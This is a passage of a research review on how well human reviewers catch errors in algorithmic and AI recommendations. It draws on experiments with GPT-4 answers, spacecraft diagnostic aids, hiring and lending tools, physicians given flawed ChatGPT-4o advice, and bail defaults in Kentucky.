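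Recchia and colleagues chart accuracy on right and wrong AI answers without printing the percentages, but the overall score limits the possible values. For a group to score 74% when a quarter of the answers are wrong, its detection rate must be slightly less than three times its wrongful override rate. For example, if participants corrected four of the 12 wrong answers, they must also have changed four or five of the 36 right ones.

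When the AI was wrong, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy and moved their sliders towards its answer by about the same amount. When the AI was right, participants with guidelines moved their sliders less towards its answer. The guidelines therefore made people more doubtful about correct answers without helping them recognise wrong ones.

One reason may be that many of the guidelines were poor. Experts judged that 28 of the 72 guidelines for the twelve questions GPT-4 had answered wrongly would probably lead a non-expert in a helpful direction. Even of the 43 that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 22 were helpful. Each question had at least one helpful guideline, but a participant who knew no Lojban or surgery had little chance of telling which guidelines were helpful.

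For example, one Lojban question asked for the better translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by one word. The useful guidelines were to look up those two words. Others suggested checking how "At the funeral, I" and "can only" were translated, but these translations were the same in both options. A participant who checked them could confirm part of the AI's reasoning without learning anything about which answer was right.

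The instructions for the first 67 participants may have encouraged this kind of checking. If they reached a conclusion early, they had to spend the rest of the 20 minutes verifying claims in the AI's answer that they had not yet investigated. In this group, people with guidelines did significantly worse than people without them (72% compared with 74%). The other 39 participants could stop when they felt that more research would not help, and earned $15 for each correct answer. Among them, people with guidelines did not score significantly differently from people without them (75% compared with 74%). The second group was smaller and several things had changed at once, so it's unclear which change mattered, if any did.

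Doing research also made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who found support for any of the AI's claims became more confident in its conclusion. This is plausible, since a wrong answer can contain many true statements. If a chatbot drafts a loan refusal that quotes the bank's lending rules accurately but applies them to the wrong customer, a reviewer who checks only the quotations will find no errors.

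The experiment doesn't establish that confirmation bias was the cause, though. Web pages may also mislead people on the questions that GPT-4 answered wrongly, so an unbiased person who read them could have become more confident in the wrong answer too. To separate these explanations, the researchers would have to compare how people's beliefs changed on the same questions with and without the AI's answer.

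The ten people who never saw an AI answer had a similar average score, but their scores varied much more. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants in the main experiment, and two scored only 50% and 58%. Seeing the AI's answers may have moved the scores of both good and bad researchers towards 75%. But the experimenters did not assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few to show how common such high scores would be.

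All 106 participants in the main experiment judged first in a sense, because they had formed an impression before they saw the AI's answer. But they knew so little about the subjects that their impressions were close to chance, averaging about 54% for the correct answer. People with no real opinion of their own have little basis for resisting the AI's. A rule to judge first would also have to give reviewers time to do the research before they see the output.

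### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues also tested a shorter procedure, in which people questioned the AI system itself. They recruited 192 people through Prolific, who each answered four questions on similar subjects with the help of GPT-3.5, an older model. Participants guessed, talked to the model for as long as they wanted, and answered again. The researchers had tested the model on the questions beforehand and gave each participant three it got right and one it got wrong.

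The tutorial recommended asking the model about specific facts, asking about each possible answer in a separate true-or-false question, and restarting the conversation to see whether the model contradicted itself. Every participant received this advice, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Half of the participants also had to read an argument for each of the two answers before they began. Their instructions said that at least one argument had to contain a problem, and that both might.

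Participants with both arguments answered correctly 73% of the time, compared with 69% for those without them. The improvement in accuracy from first to final answer did not differ significantly between the groups. However, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate when the model was wrong, and the researchers found no sign that they did worse when it was right. If the whole four-point difference came from cases where the model was wrong, which made up a quarter of the total, the arguments raised the detection rate by about 16 percentage points.

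This result is promising because it looks like an improvement in sensitivity, whereas judging first seems mainly to make people more willing to disagree. But the researchers had not planned the analysis in advance, so the result needs to be replicated. Reading the arguments also made people less confident in a model that was usually right, so the probabilities they gave were less accurate.

Across both groups, participants ended with the correct answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, a detection rate of 37.5%. Their overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they ended with the wrong answer in about 18% of the cases where the model was right. The detection rate was therefore about twice this wrongful override rate. Because the model was wrong in a quarter of cases, the detection rate would have had to be more than three times the wrongful override rate for participants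 to be more accurate than the model.

Even 37.5% is too high an estimate of how many errors they found. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model had given the wrong answer beforehand but supported the correct one during the conversation. In another 12, participants chose the answer by mistake, already knew it, broke the rules or learned nothing useful. In the remaining 40, they noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or used its replies to work out the answer. The researchers caution that looking for contradictions would not work against a system that is consistently wrong.

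Longer questioning does not always help. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people using a language model did better on factual questions than either people or the model alone. Participants who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered wrongly. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more errors, so the extra messages may not have caused the errors.

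But the pattern also fits a much simpler procedure, in which people answer the questions they can and accept the model's answer to the rest. This takes little effort and avoids most wrongful overrides. It depends on reviewers knowing things that the model doesn't, so it becomes less useful as models improve.

### When a correction takes more work than acceptance

The form reviewers use to record their decisions may also make one decision easier than the other. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, each participant checked ten suggested figures and could accept each one by marking it as correct. Half of the participants could reject a figure just as easily, while the other half had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one.

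The researchers also varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, and offered half of the participants a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven suggestions, of which four were wrong and three were correct.

Participants who had to supply the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions. The paper's abstract emphasises that they missed more errors, but they also made fewer wrongful overrides. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but this difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes to AI and time spent.

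Beck and colleagues show the sizes of the two changes only in a chart, but their relation can be worked out from the accuracy figures. With four wrong suggestions and three right ones, if accuracy did not change, the wrongful override rate fell by four percentage points for every three points that the detection rate fell. If accuracy really rose by two points, the wrongful override rate fell by at least 4.7 points more than that.

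The requirement could therefore be useful to an organisation whose algorithm is usually right. Suppose it lowers a bank's detection rate by three points and its wrongful override rate by four. If the bank's software gets 100 of 1,000 decisions wrong, reviewers would miss three more errors but make 36 fewer wrongful overrides. The requirement would be worth having even if a missed error did ten times as much harm as a wrongful override. This assumes that reviewers would react the same way when errors are much rarer than in the experiment, which nobody can tell from these results.

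A small calculation shows why additional work has this effect. Let p be how likely the reviewer thinks it is that the suggestion is wrong, V the value to her of a correct decision, and k the effort of typing in the right figure. Accepting the suggestion is worth (1 − p)V to her, and rejecting it is worth pV − k. She does best to reject it only if:

p > ½ + k/(2V)

Without the extra work, she should reject any suggestion more likely to be wrong than right. If she values a correct decision at 6p and avoiding the typing at 1p, she should reject only suggestions that are at least 58% likely to be wrong. The requirement therefore changes her criterion but not her sensitivity.

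Participants received the same basic pay whatever they answered, so those without a bonus had almost no financial reason to decide correctly. If they had been purely selfish, they would never have typed in a figure. Many did, which suggests that they cared about getting the answer right.

The bonus may have had no consistent effect because it was worth just 75p and went only to the most accurate 10%, a group many participants may have thought they had no chance of joining. Participants may also have been trying as hard as they could already.

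The kinds of errors participants missed support this second explanation. Participants caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes and about 77% of those that used a figure from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions, but only 31% of those that required understanding the rules for what counts. In one table, the suggested figure was correct but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know a technical distinction between two ways of measuring emissions, and 79% of participants rejected it. They needed clearer criteria, because a better checking procedure would not have told them about that distinction.

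Where the extra work discourages corrections, Beck and colleagues recommend having one group of reviewers judge whether each suggestion is right and another group correct the ones the first rejects. This makes accepting and rejecting equally easy, but it needs more people, and the second group has to read the same document again. It would also bring back the wrongful overrides that the requirement had prevented, unless the second group could reinstate correct suggestions.

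The experiment scored participants only on whether they marked each suggestion correctly, not on the figure they typed in. Someone who noticed an error but replaced it with another wrong figure therefore counted as having caught it. For an organisation that uses the corrected figures, the detection rate would be lower than in the study.

Conclusions about reviewers can depend on the share of wrong suggestions in the test. The sceptical participants were more accurate because they missed fewer errors, but they also made more wrongful overrides. The test had four wrong suggestions for every three right ones, so a reviewer would improve the results as long as her detection rate was more than three quarters of her wrongful override rate. If only one suggestion in ten had been wrong, the sceptical participants might have been less accurate than the others.

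The quality of the first three suggestions had no clear effect on how people treated the rest. Three errors in a row could make a reviewer more suspicious only if she noticed them. An organisation can't rely on reviewers to judge a system's reliability from the first few cases they see.

### Choosing a procedure

The procedures affect the two types of error in different ways:

| Procedure | Extra effort | Missed errors | Wrongful overrides |
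|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing first, waiting or asking for advice (Buçinca and colleagues) | 30 seconds per case for the wait | Fewer | Not reported, probably more |
| Provisional diagnosis first (Fogliato and colleagues) | No measurable extra time | Fewer | More |
| Research guidelines (Recchia and colleagues) | Up to six questions to look up | No clear change | No clear change |
| Arguments for both answers (Recchia and colleagues) | Two more texts to read | Fewer | No clear change |
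| Supplying the correct value (Beck and colleagues) | One more entry per override | More | Fewer |

Whether judging first is worthwhile depends on how often the algorithm is wrong. In the experiment with meals, the forcing procedures raised the detection rate by 19 percentage points and, by the rough estimate above, raised the wrongful override rate by about five. With those changes, they reduce total errors only if the algorithm is wrong in more than about 21% of cases. If it is wrong in 10%, reviewers of 1,000 cases would catch 19 more errors but wrongly override about 45 more correct decisions.

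Time also limits how widely an organisation can use such a procedure. The recruiters at Jobindex have about 106 CVs per job, so a 30-second wait per CV would add about 53 minutes to each job. Most of that time would go on applicants whom the algorithm had matched correctly.

An employer who knows where the software tends to fail could use the demanding procedure only there. For the marketing post, the software could show recruiters most scores immediately but hide the score of anyone with an older or foreign degree until the recruiter has compared the degree with the job description. The algorithm would be wrong more often in this group than among all applicants, so the extra overrides would be more likely to correct an error. None of these experiments tested such a selective procedure, and it would miss any type of error the employer did not know about.

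## Written instruction compared with practice on system errors

An employer that knows its software misreads older degrees can say so in the instructions. It could also give recruiters a practice batch that includes a few applicants with older degrees, then tell them which ones they missed. A recruiter can read the warning in seconds, but the practice batch might take an hour, so it has to prevent more errors to be worth the time.

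### Missed alarms on a simulated spacecraft

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, compared a warning alone with a warning followed by practice. They analysed the results of 23 engineering students who supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and listed the repair steps. Students could check the aid by clicking on displays of tank levels, gas flows and recent readings, so the researchers had a record of what each student looked at.

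In the first session, the students practised finding and repairing faults by hand. In the second, the researchers warned all of them that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid then handled ten practice faults perfectly. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done.

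Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes and encountered 14 faults. The aid handled 11 of them correctly, raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults, and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in practice |
|---|---|---|
| Displays opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
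| Relevant displays opened to check a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Practice made a large difference to whether students noticed the first missed alarm. The groups were tiny, and the percentages for the warning-only group seem to leave out two or three students without explanation. But even if two missing students had noticed the missed alarm, 8 of the 12 in that group would have overlooked it, compared with 2 of 11 in the group that practiced.

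By the second missed alarm, the students who had only read or heard the warning had almost caught up with those who had practised on system errors. Experiencing one failure apparently taught them what the others had learned in training. In a simulation that first failure harms no one, but in a hospital or a recruitment office it affects a real patient or applicant.

Practice on missed alarms did not help students avoid following the wrong diagnosis, which 17 of the 23 followed. Those who avoided it had opened 89% of the relevant displays during the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it. But about a fifth of the students who followed it had opened every display they needed to prove it wrong.

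An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, used the opposite arrangement, in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during practice. Participants who had seen these errors went on to check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than participants who had only received a warning, but they did not monitor the system more closely while the aid reported no fault. Practice therefore seems to teach people to distrust the particular function that failed. A recruiter who practises on overrated applicants might learn to read the CVs of high scorers closely but still never open the page of the applicant with the Magister.

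Every group in the 2008 experiment received a warning, so the experiment can't show that the warning was useless. In the Graz recruitment experiment, a similar warning led people to open more pages. The experimenter also told the students who experienced missed alarms how many faults they had noticed, and this feedback may have mattered as much as the failures themselves. Bahner and colleagues do not report how often either group rejected a correct diagnosis, so it is unknown whether the extra vigilance made this error more common.

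Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) review the research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and conclude that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is fair if it means that no training removes the bias completely, since 18% of the trained students still overlooked each missed alarm. But it would be too pessimistic to claim that training makes no difference.

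### Sixteen rounds with a biased algorithm

In the spacecraft experiment, two failures were enough to change how people worked. In *Advised by an Algorithm*, Biermann, Horton and Walter (2025) gave people many more failures but found no such learning in some groups. They had 1,263 people in the United States estimate the number of dots in each of 16 images. Each image had between 942 and 3,084 dots, too many to count in the minute available. Participants made a first guess, saw an algorithm's estimate and guessed again.

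The algorithm counted the dots in three small areas near the edge of the image and scaled up the average. The dots were denser in the middle, so its estimates were consistently too low. Some participants received only an explanation, which marked the three areas on the image and described the calculation but did not mention that the estimates were too low. Others saw only the correct number after each round, some received both, and some received neither.

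The table converts the paper's averages from logarithms into factors. A factor of 2 means the final guess was typically half or double the number in question.

| | Neither | Explanation | Correct answers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the algorithm's estimate | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| Distance from the true number | 2.5 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 |

People who read the explanation moved away from the algorithm, but they also ended up further from the truth. Part of this loss of accuracy came from implausible guesses below 100, which were more common among people who had read the explanation. Some of them may have misunderstood the marked areas or lost patience. Without these guesses, the loss is much smaller and only just statistically significant (p = 0.047). An earlier version of the paper, *Algorithmic Advice as a Credence Good* (2022), says that the explanation "remarkably decreases"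 performance. The current version concludes only that the explanation does not improve performance.

An opinion piece in The Parliament Magazine describes the finding as a failure to learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of experience. This description leaves out the people who saw the correct answers and improved. It also implies that disregarding the algorithm would have been wise. In the group with no help, the algorithm's estimate was closer to the truth than the average first guess in 14 of the 16 rounds. These participants would have done best to take the algorithm's number and raise it, but they had no way of knowing by how much.

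Walter (2023) concludes in *Human Oversight Done Right* that recognising a poor recommendation and correcting it are separate skills. The distinction matters less for yes-or-no decisions than for decisions such as setting a credit limit, where a loan officer has to choose an amount. It is uncertain how many participants recognised the bias. The main evidence is that their guesses were further from the algorithm's, but typing zero out of annoyance also moves a guess away from the algorithm's.

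The correct answers helped, but they may have taught people more about the images than about the algorithm. Someone who noticed that the answers ranged from about 900 to 3,100 could have typed 1,700 every time, without seeing the algorithm's estimate, and never been off by more than a factor of about 1.8. Biermann and colleagues acknowledge that the answers gave people a reference point for later guesses. A written instruction giving the usual range might have produced much of the same improvement, but the experiment did not include one.

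People who received both written instruction and the correct answers did no better than those who received neither, and clearly worse than those who saw only the correct answers. Adding written instruction to useful feedback can apparently make people perform worse if the instruction confuses them.

Another 302 participants received both kinds of help. In every second image they saw, the dots were evenly spread, which made the algorithm accurate. Final guesses were closer to the algorithm's estimate on these images, and Biermann and colleagues infer that people can learn when to rely on it. This may be true, but the result doesn't establish it, because anyone who guesses well will be close to an accurate estimate, even if they ignore the algorithm. How far people moved from their first guess towards the algorithm's estimate would be better evidence.

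### Why experience helped in one experiment and not the other

When people received neither the correct answers nor an explanation, their second guesses were, on average, closer to the algorithm's answer than their first guesses in all 16 rounds. They showed no sign of learning from the 16 errors they saw, whereas the engineering students changed their behaviour after two.

Feedback is the most obvious difference. The experimenter told the students how well they had detected the practice faults, and during the test a fault they missed drove the readings far out of range. The people who guessed dots without seeing the answers never found out that anything had gone wrong.

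The errors also differed in how easily people could recognise them. The students had practised diagnosing faults by hand and knew which displays to open, but someone who guesses 2,000 dots and sees an estimate of 900 knows only that one of the two numbers is wrong. In their final comments, some participants in the group with no help wrote that the algorithm's estimates were too low, while another thought they were too high.

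More frequent errors do not make up for this. The aid's two failures stood out against eight correct alarms, while the dot algorithm was wrong in the same direction every time, so no round looked unusual. Frequent errors in practice can also lead people who do recognise them to expect too many later. The aid missed 20% of the practice faults. If recruiters practise on a batch with that error rate and then work with software that is wrong in 1% of cases, they may override far too many correct scores. Stating the real error rate in the instructions might counter this, but neither experiment tested it.

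The explanation of the dot algorithm was also indirect. It described a mechanism and left readers to infer the error, as the text about the Graz dashboard did. A fairer test of written instruction would have been to tell readers that the estimate is too low when the dots crowd in the middle, and that they should raise it.

### Physicians with twenty hours of training

The participants in Qazi and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) had far more preparation. All 44 were physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. The trial's registration, reproduced in ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, required at least ten hours of training, including hands-on practice.

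The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult recommendations from the language model ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual resources. For half of the physicians, chosen at random, the recommendations contained deliberate errors in three cases. The other half's recommendations had no deliberate errors. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

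| | No planted errors | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

Under the plan in *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), the reasoning score gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and sensible next steps. Both rows are averages over all six cases, which hides how badly the physicians did on the three with planted errors. If those errors had no effect on the other three cases, the unadjusted gap of 14.4 points in top diagnoses would be about 29 points on the flawed cases, where physicians would have been right only about 62% of the time.

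Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias, but some of it probably came from the lack of useful advice. The comparison group received recommendations without planted errors on the same cases. A physician who recognized a wrong recommendation and diagnosed the patient alone didn't have that help, and might have scored lower even without deferring to the model. A third group with no recommendations would have shown how much of the loss came from following bad advice.

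In the trial, wrong advice still misled physicians who had 20 hours of training. The trial can't show whether the training helped, because every physician had taken the course, and untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or more. The course dealt with language models in general, while the planted errors were subtle mistakes about particular patients, so a physician could know that models invent findings and still miss an invented one.

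Newer studies do not separate reading from practice either. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial of a prompt to encourage scrutiny. All 72 physicians in the trial had already had AI training. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI and then did an exercise with a chatbot. Because the pilot combined the two, the contribution of each is hard to identify.

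### What to write down and what to practise

Reviewers can probably learn any fact from written instructions if they can apply it as soon as the relevant case appears. This includes the criteria for a correct decision, and which kinds of output tend to be wrong, in which direction and how often. The labelling experiments support this for criteria. There is less evidence for known errors, because the texts in these experiments mostly described a mechanism or gave a general warning.

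People seem to need practice to keep checking when nothing prompts them to. In Skitka's study, explaining the errors people make with automated aids did not reduce the number of unannounced events that participants missed. Practice with missed alarms did reduce such misses among the engineering students. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense because a recruiter can remember the sentence about degree titles and still not form the habit of opening low scorers' pages.

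Reviewers also need feedback to learn how their judgement compares with the system's. A loan officer cannot learn from a manual whether she judges self-employed applicants better than the software does. Walter recommends giving people feedback on their past decisions, and considers it most promising where the algorithm, the task and the people stay the same. However, the feedback people get from ordinary work is often distorted. A bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants, so an officer who learned only from outcomes would never see the harm done when she was too strict. To show her that harm, the bank would need practice cases for which it already has a sound reference answer, including both applications that the software wrongly refused and ones it rightly refused.

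## Evidence from professionals and deployed systems

An organisation that gives its reviewers new instructions usually changes other things around the same time. Suppose a content moderation company replaces the standard "remove posts that glorify violence" with a list of specific features, and its moderators make fewer errors the following month. The company may also have retrained the software that flags posts, hired new moderators, or received posts that were easier to judge. To attribute the improvement to the list, the company would have to give the list to only some moderators and have both groups check similar posts flagged by the same software.

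A before-and-after comparison of error rates would also need a reference answer that stays the same when the rule changes. Otherwise, if a new rule bans pictures of weapons, a moderator's decision to keep such a picture becomes an error even though the moderator is deciding the same way as before. Appeals are a poor substitute because people don't appeal when a moderator wrongly leaves their own post up. Laux and colleagues give the example of Facebook, which supplements its public standards with detailed internal rules, but they include no before-and-after error rates.

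Three studies of professionals, one in child welfare, one in hiring and lending, and one in bail courts, each meet only part of this test.

### Wrong risk scores at a child welfare hotline

When someone reports possible child abuse or neglect to the hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county gave these workers a tool that uses administrative records about the family to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the score for a child's risk of removal from home is 18 or more, the tool labels the call a "mandatory screen-in". The worker can still close the call without an investigation if a supervisor approves.

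A fault made the database return zeros for some of the facts the tool uses, so some of the scores were wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers had seen. They analysed 11,802 calls, leaving out those the law required the county to investigate. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right.

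Of the calls labelled mandatory, workers sent 66% for investigation, so they overrode 34% of the labels. Where the label was wrong, they sent 57%, overriding 43%. They must therefore have overridden less than 34% of the correct labels. A rough estimate is 29%, because workers sent 71% of all calls that deserved the label, and this share hardly depended on the score they saw.

Call workers were better at telling calls apart when the displayed score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they sent almost 60% of the underestimated ones for investigation, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the families and accepted more than half of the underestimated cases in this range for services, compared with 15% of the others, which suggests that the call workers had recognised real need. But nobody visited the families whose calls were closed,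 so the study doesn't show how many children the call workers missed.

The recalculated score also does not fully determine the right decision. A worker may have a good reason to close a high-risk call, for example if the county has just investigated the same family. Some recalculated scores also reflect later developments, such as a change in which adult the county regards as the perpetrator, so a worker who did not correct the original score may have had no way of knowing it was wrong.

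De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had other information. They heard the call, and they could look up the family's correct history in the same records the tool had misread. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Sele and Chugunova's participants, by contrast, had only the facts the model had used, and they did not recognise its worst predictions.

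The workers may not have noticed that any score was wrong. A worker who relied mostly on the call and the records, paying little attention to the tool, would also agree with the corrected score more often than with the faulty one. The workers did not ignore the tool entirely, since the share they investigated of calls with a corrected score of "mandatory" rose from 58% before the tool was introduced to 71% afterwards. But that share was about the same whether the displayed score was high or low, so the label is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

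The study is therefore good evidence that experienced reviewers with independent information can avoid following many wrong scores. It cannot establish whether their instructions helped, because all the workers had the same ones. Requiring a supervisor's approval may have prevented some corrections, but the study had no group without this requirement for comparison. Comparing calls just below the threshold of 18 with calls just above it would better isolate the effect of the label, because the families would be similar.

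### Professionals advised by a fair or a discriminatory system

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues varied the algorithm in an experiment with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The job and loan applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they received money and decided how much to return. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had done the sums or how much that person had returned.

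The professionals saw each applicant's gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score. The researchers divided them into three groups:

- 460 decided without an AI system.
- 474 saw grades from a "fair" system that did not use gender or nationality.
- 477 saw grades from a "generic" system that used both. It strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

The researchers told the second group that relying on the system would ensure they did not discriminate by gender or nationality. They told the third group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. But the two groups followed their systems equally often. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two points higher, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time.

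Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair system, and they favoured men when they used the generic one. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the professionals showed algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject an algorithm's advice, rather than automation bias. The low rate of agreement supports the claim of aversion, but a group can reject most of a system's influence and still take on its bias. The generic system reversed the direction of gender discrimination among people who had read that it might do so, which is hard to reconcile with an absence of automation bias.

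The result is discouraging for warnings about discrimination, but the experiment changed the text and the advice together, so the professionals might have followed the generic system even more often without the warning. The warning also didn't explain how to remove the bias. The professionals could see how much each characteristic had contributed to an applicant's grade, but nobody told them to subtract the points for gender.

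Whether an override was an error depends on what the employer wanted. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system every time, so if the employer wanted performance, they made many wrongful overrides, but if the employer wanted equal treatment, choosing a woman whom the generic system had marked down for her gender could be a correction. The generic system predicted performance more accurately than the other (91.7% compared with 84.5% in lending), although both figures may be too high because the researchers had no separate test data. An instruction to "choose the best applicant fairly" leaves the reviewer to decide how much predicted performance to give up for equal treatment.

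Thirteen of the professionals said in follow-up interviews and workshops that they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They also wanted more guidance on what to look for when deciding whether to override, and complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the system's had been right. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the other 1,398, but their comments suggest that giving reviewers general permission to override may have little effect if they believe their employer would prefer them not to.

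### A default for judges in Kentucky

Kentucky changed the guidance for its judges without changing the algorithm. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to require money bail, which is money the defendant must put up to go home before trial. In Kentucky, a court officer describes the case to the judge by telephone, usually within a day, and the judge decides in a few minutes.

The officer also calculates a risk score from a checklist. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the version used in 2011. For example, a defendant received 7 points for a new charge while another case was pending and 1 point for an earlier felony conviction. Up to 5 points counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate and 14 to 24 as high. Judges heard the risk level but not the number of points.

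In June 2011 a new law recommended that judges set no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. A judge could depart from this default by giving the officer a reason, which could be as short as "flight risk". The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants, so they provide a comparison group.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, analysed about 131,000 bail decisions made from March 2011 to June 2013, while the checklist stayed the same. Before the law, judges set no money bail for 31% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The new policy raised this share by 15 percentage points, with no similar change for high-risk defendants.

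The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional, and this could explain some of the increase. Albright estimates that judges were already using the risk level in about 80% of cases, and isolates the effect of the default in two ways.

One analysis compares defendants on either side of the threshold. A defendant with 13 points is about as risky as one with 14, but only the first gets the recommendation. After the law, defendants just below the threshold were 12.7 percentage points more likely to avoid money bail than those just above it. Before the law, the gap was already 6.5 percentage points, partly because judges heard "moderate" for one defendant and "high" for the other. The gap therefore grew by 6.2 percentage points. Allowing for judges who had not used the risk level before, the estimated effect of the default itself is between 4.6 and 6.2 percentage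 points on a baseline of 16%, an increase of 30% to 40%.

The other comparison uses people arrested for misdemeanours who had no points. Judges could already tell that these defendants were low risk, so the label added little information. The share without money bail still rose by about 15 percentage points, from 66%. This is the clearest sign that the default itself changed decisions.

The data cover less than three months before the law, which makes it hard to rule out an earlier trend. The law also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the cases comparable. Albright's study is still the closest to a field test of instructions among those described here. Research on immigration detention in the United States found that release rates fell by half after the authorities removed recommendations to release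 people, but the algorithm's predictions changed at the same time.

### How a default can change decisions

Albright argues that the default gave judges cover. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, the judge can point out that the legislature recommended it. In the model, a judge sets money bail when:

chance of misconduct × blame for a bad release > chance of detention × cost of detention

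Suppose that half of the defendants who get money bail can't pay and stay in jail, and that a judge counts each detention as a loss of 2 and each bad release as a loss of 10. Money bail then has an expected loss of 1, so the judge sets it whenever the chance of misconduct is above 10%. If the default halves the blame for a bad release, that loss falls to 5 and the threshold rises to 20%. A defendant with a 15% chance of misconduct is now released without money bail, although the judge's estimate of the risk hasn't changed. These invented figures show how an instruction can move the criterion without affecting sensitivity.

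The data are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it. Judges also had to give a reason for departing from the default, which took slightly more work than following it. Beck and colleagues' participants made fewer corrections when corrections took extra work. Some judges may instead have accepted the legislature's view of when money bail is appropriate. Albright's comparison of two theories makes it unlikely that the default worked only by informing judges about risk, but all three explanations predict more lenient decisions.

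### Departures and errors

The median Kentucky judge still overruled the default about two thirds of the time, releasing only 37% of low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail (American Constitution Society, 2018). If following the default were always correct, all of these overrides would be errors.

But the legislature chose where the default applied. About 90% of defendants had low or moderate scores, while judges had been setting no money bail for about a third. Albright calculates that a default covering only scores below 4 would have matched the judges' existing practice. A judge who set money bail for a defendant with 10 points departed from the actual default but would not have departed from the narrower one. The defendant, the risk and the decision are the same under either default, so the number of departures does not by itself measure how many decisions were wrong.

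The default also changed the conditions of release more than it changed who stayed in jail. What judges ordered changed by 15 percentage points, but the American Constitution Society reports that the release rate for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants rose by only four, from 63% to 67%. Many defendants who avoided money bail under the default would presumably have paid it and gone home anyway.

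Researchers have to compare the decisions with what defendants did to find errors, which is difficult because a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed statistical methods for this problem and found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when overriding it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. This is much stronger evidence of poor overrides than a count of how often judges depart from the algorithm, although the study measures quality only by defendants' misconduct before trial.

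More agreement with an algorithm doesn't necessarily mean fewer errors. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal shortly afterwards, and the rate of misconduct hardly changed. The judges were accountable to voters for outcomes, but voters can't see that a detained defendant would have behaved well, while they can see a crime by someone the judge released. Following a recommendation to detain was therefore safer for the judge, whether or not it was the better decision.

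Average departure rates can also hide differences in who benefits from the departures. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that Kentucky judges overrode low-risk and moderate-risk recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. In Allegheny County, they found no comparable difference in how workers treated calls that should have been labelled mandatory. Investigation rates for these calls rose for both Black and white children, and slightly more for white children.

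### Approving the actions of AI agents

Software developers now review algorithmic decisions many times a day. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, asks for permission before it changes files or runs commands on a developer's computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests.

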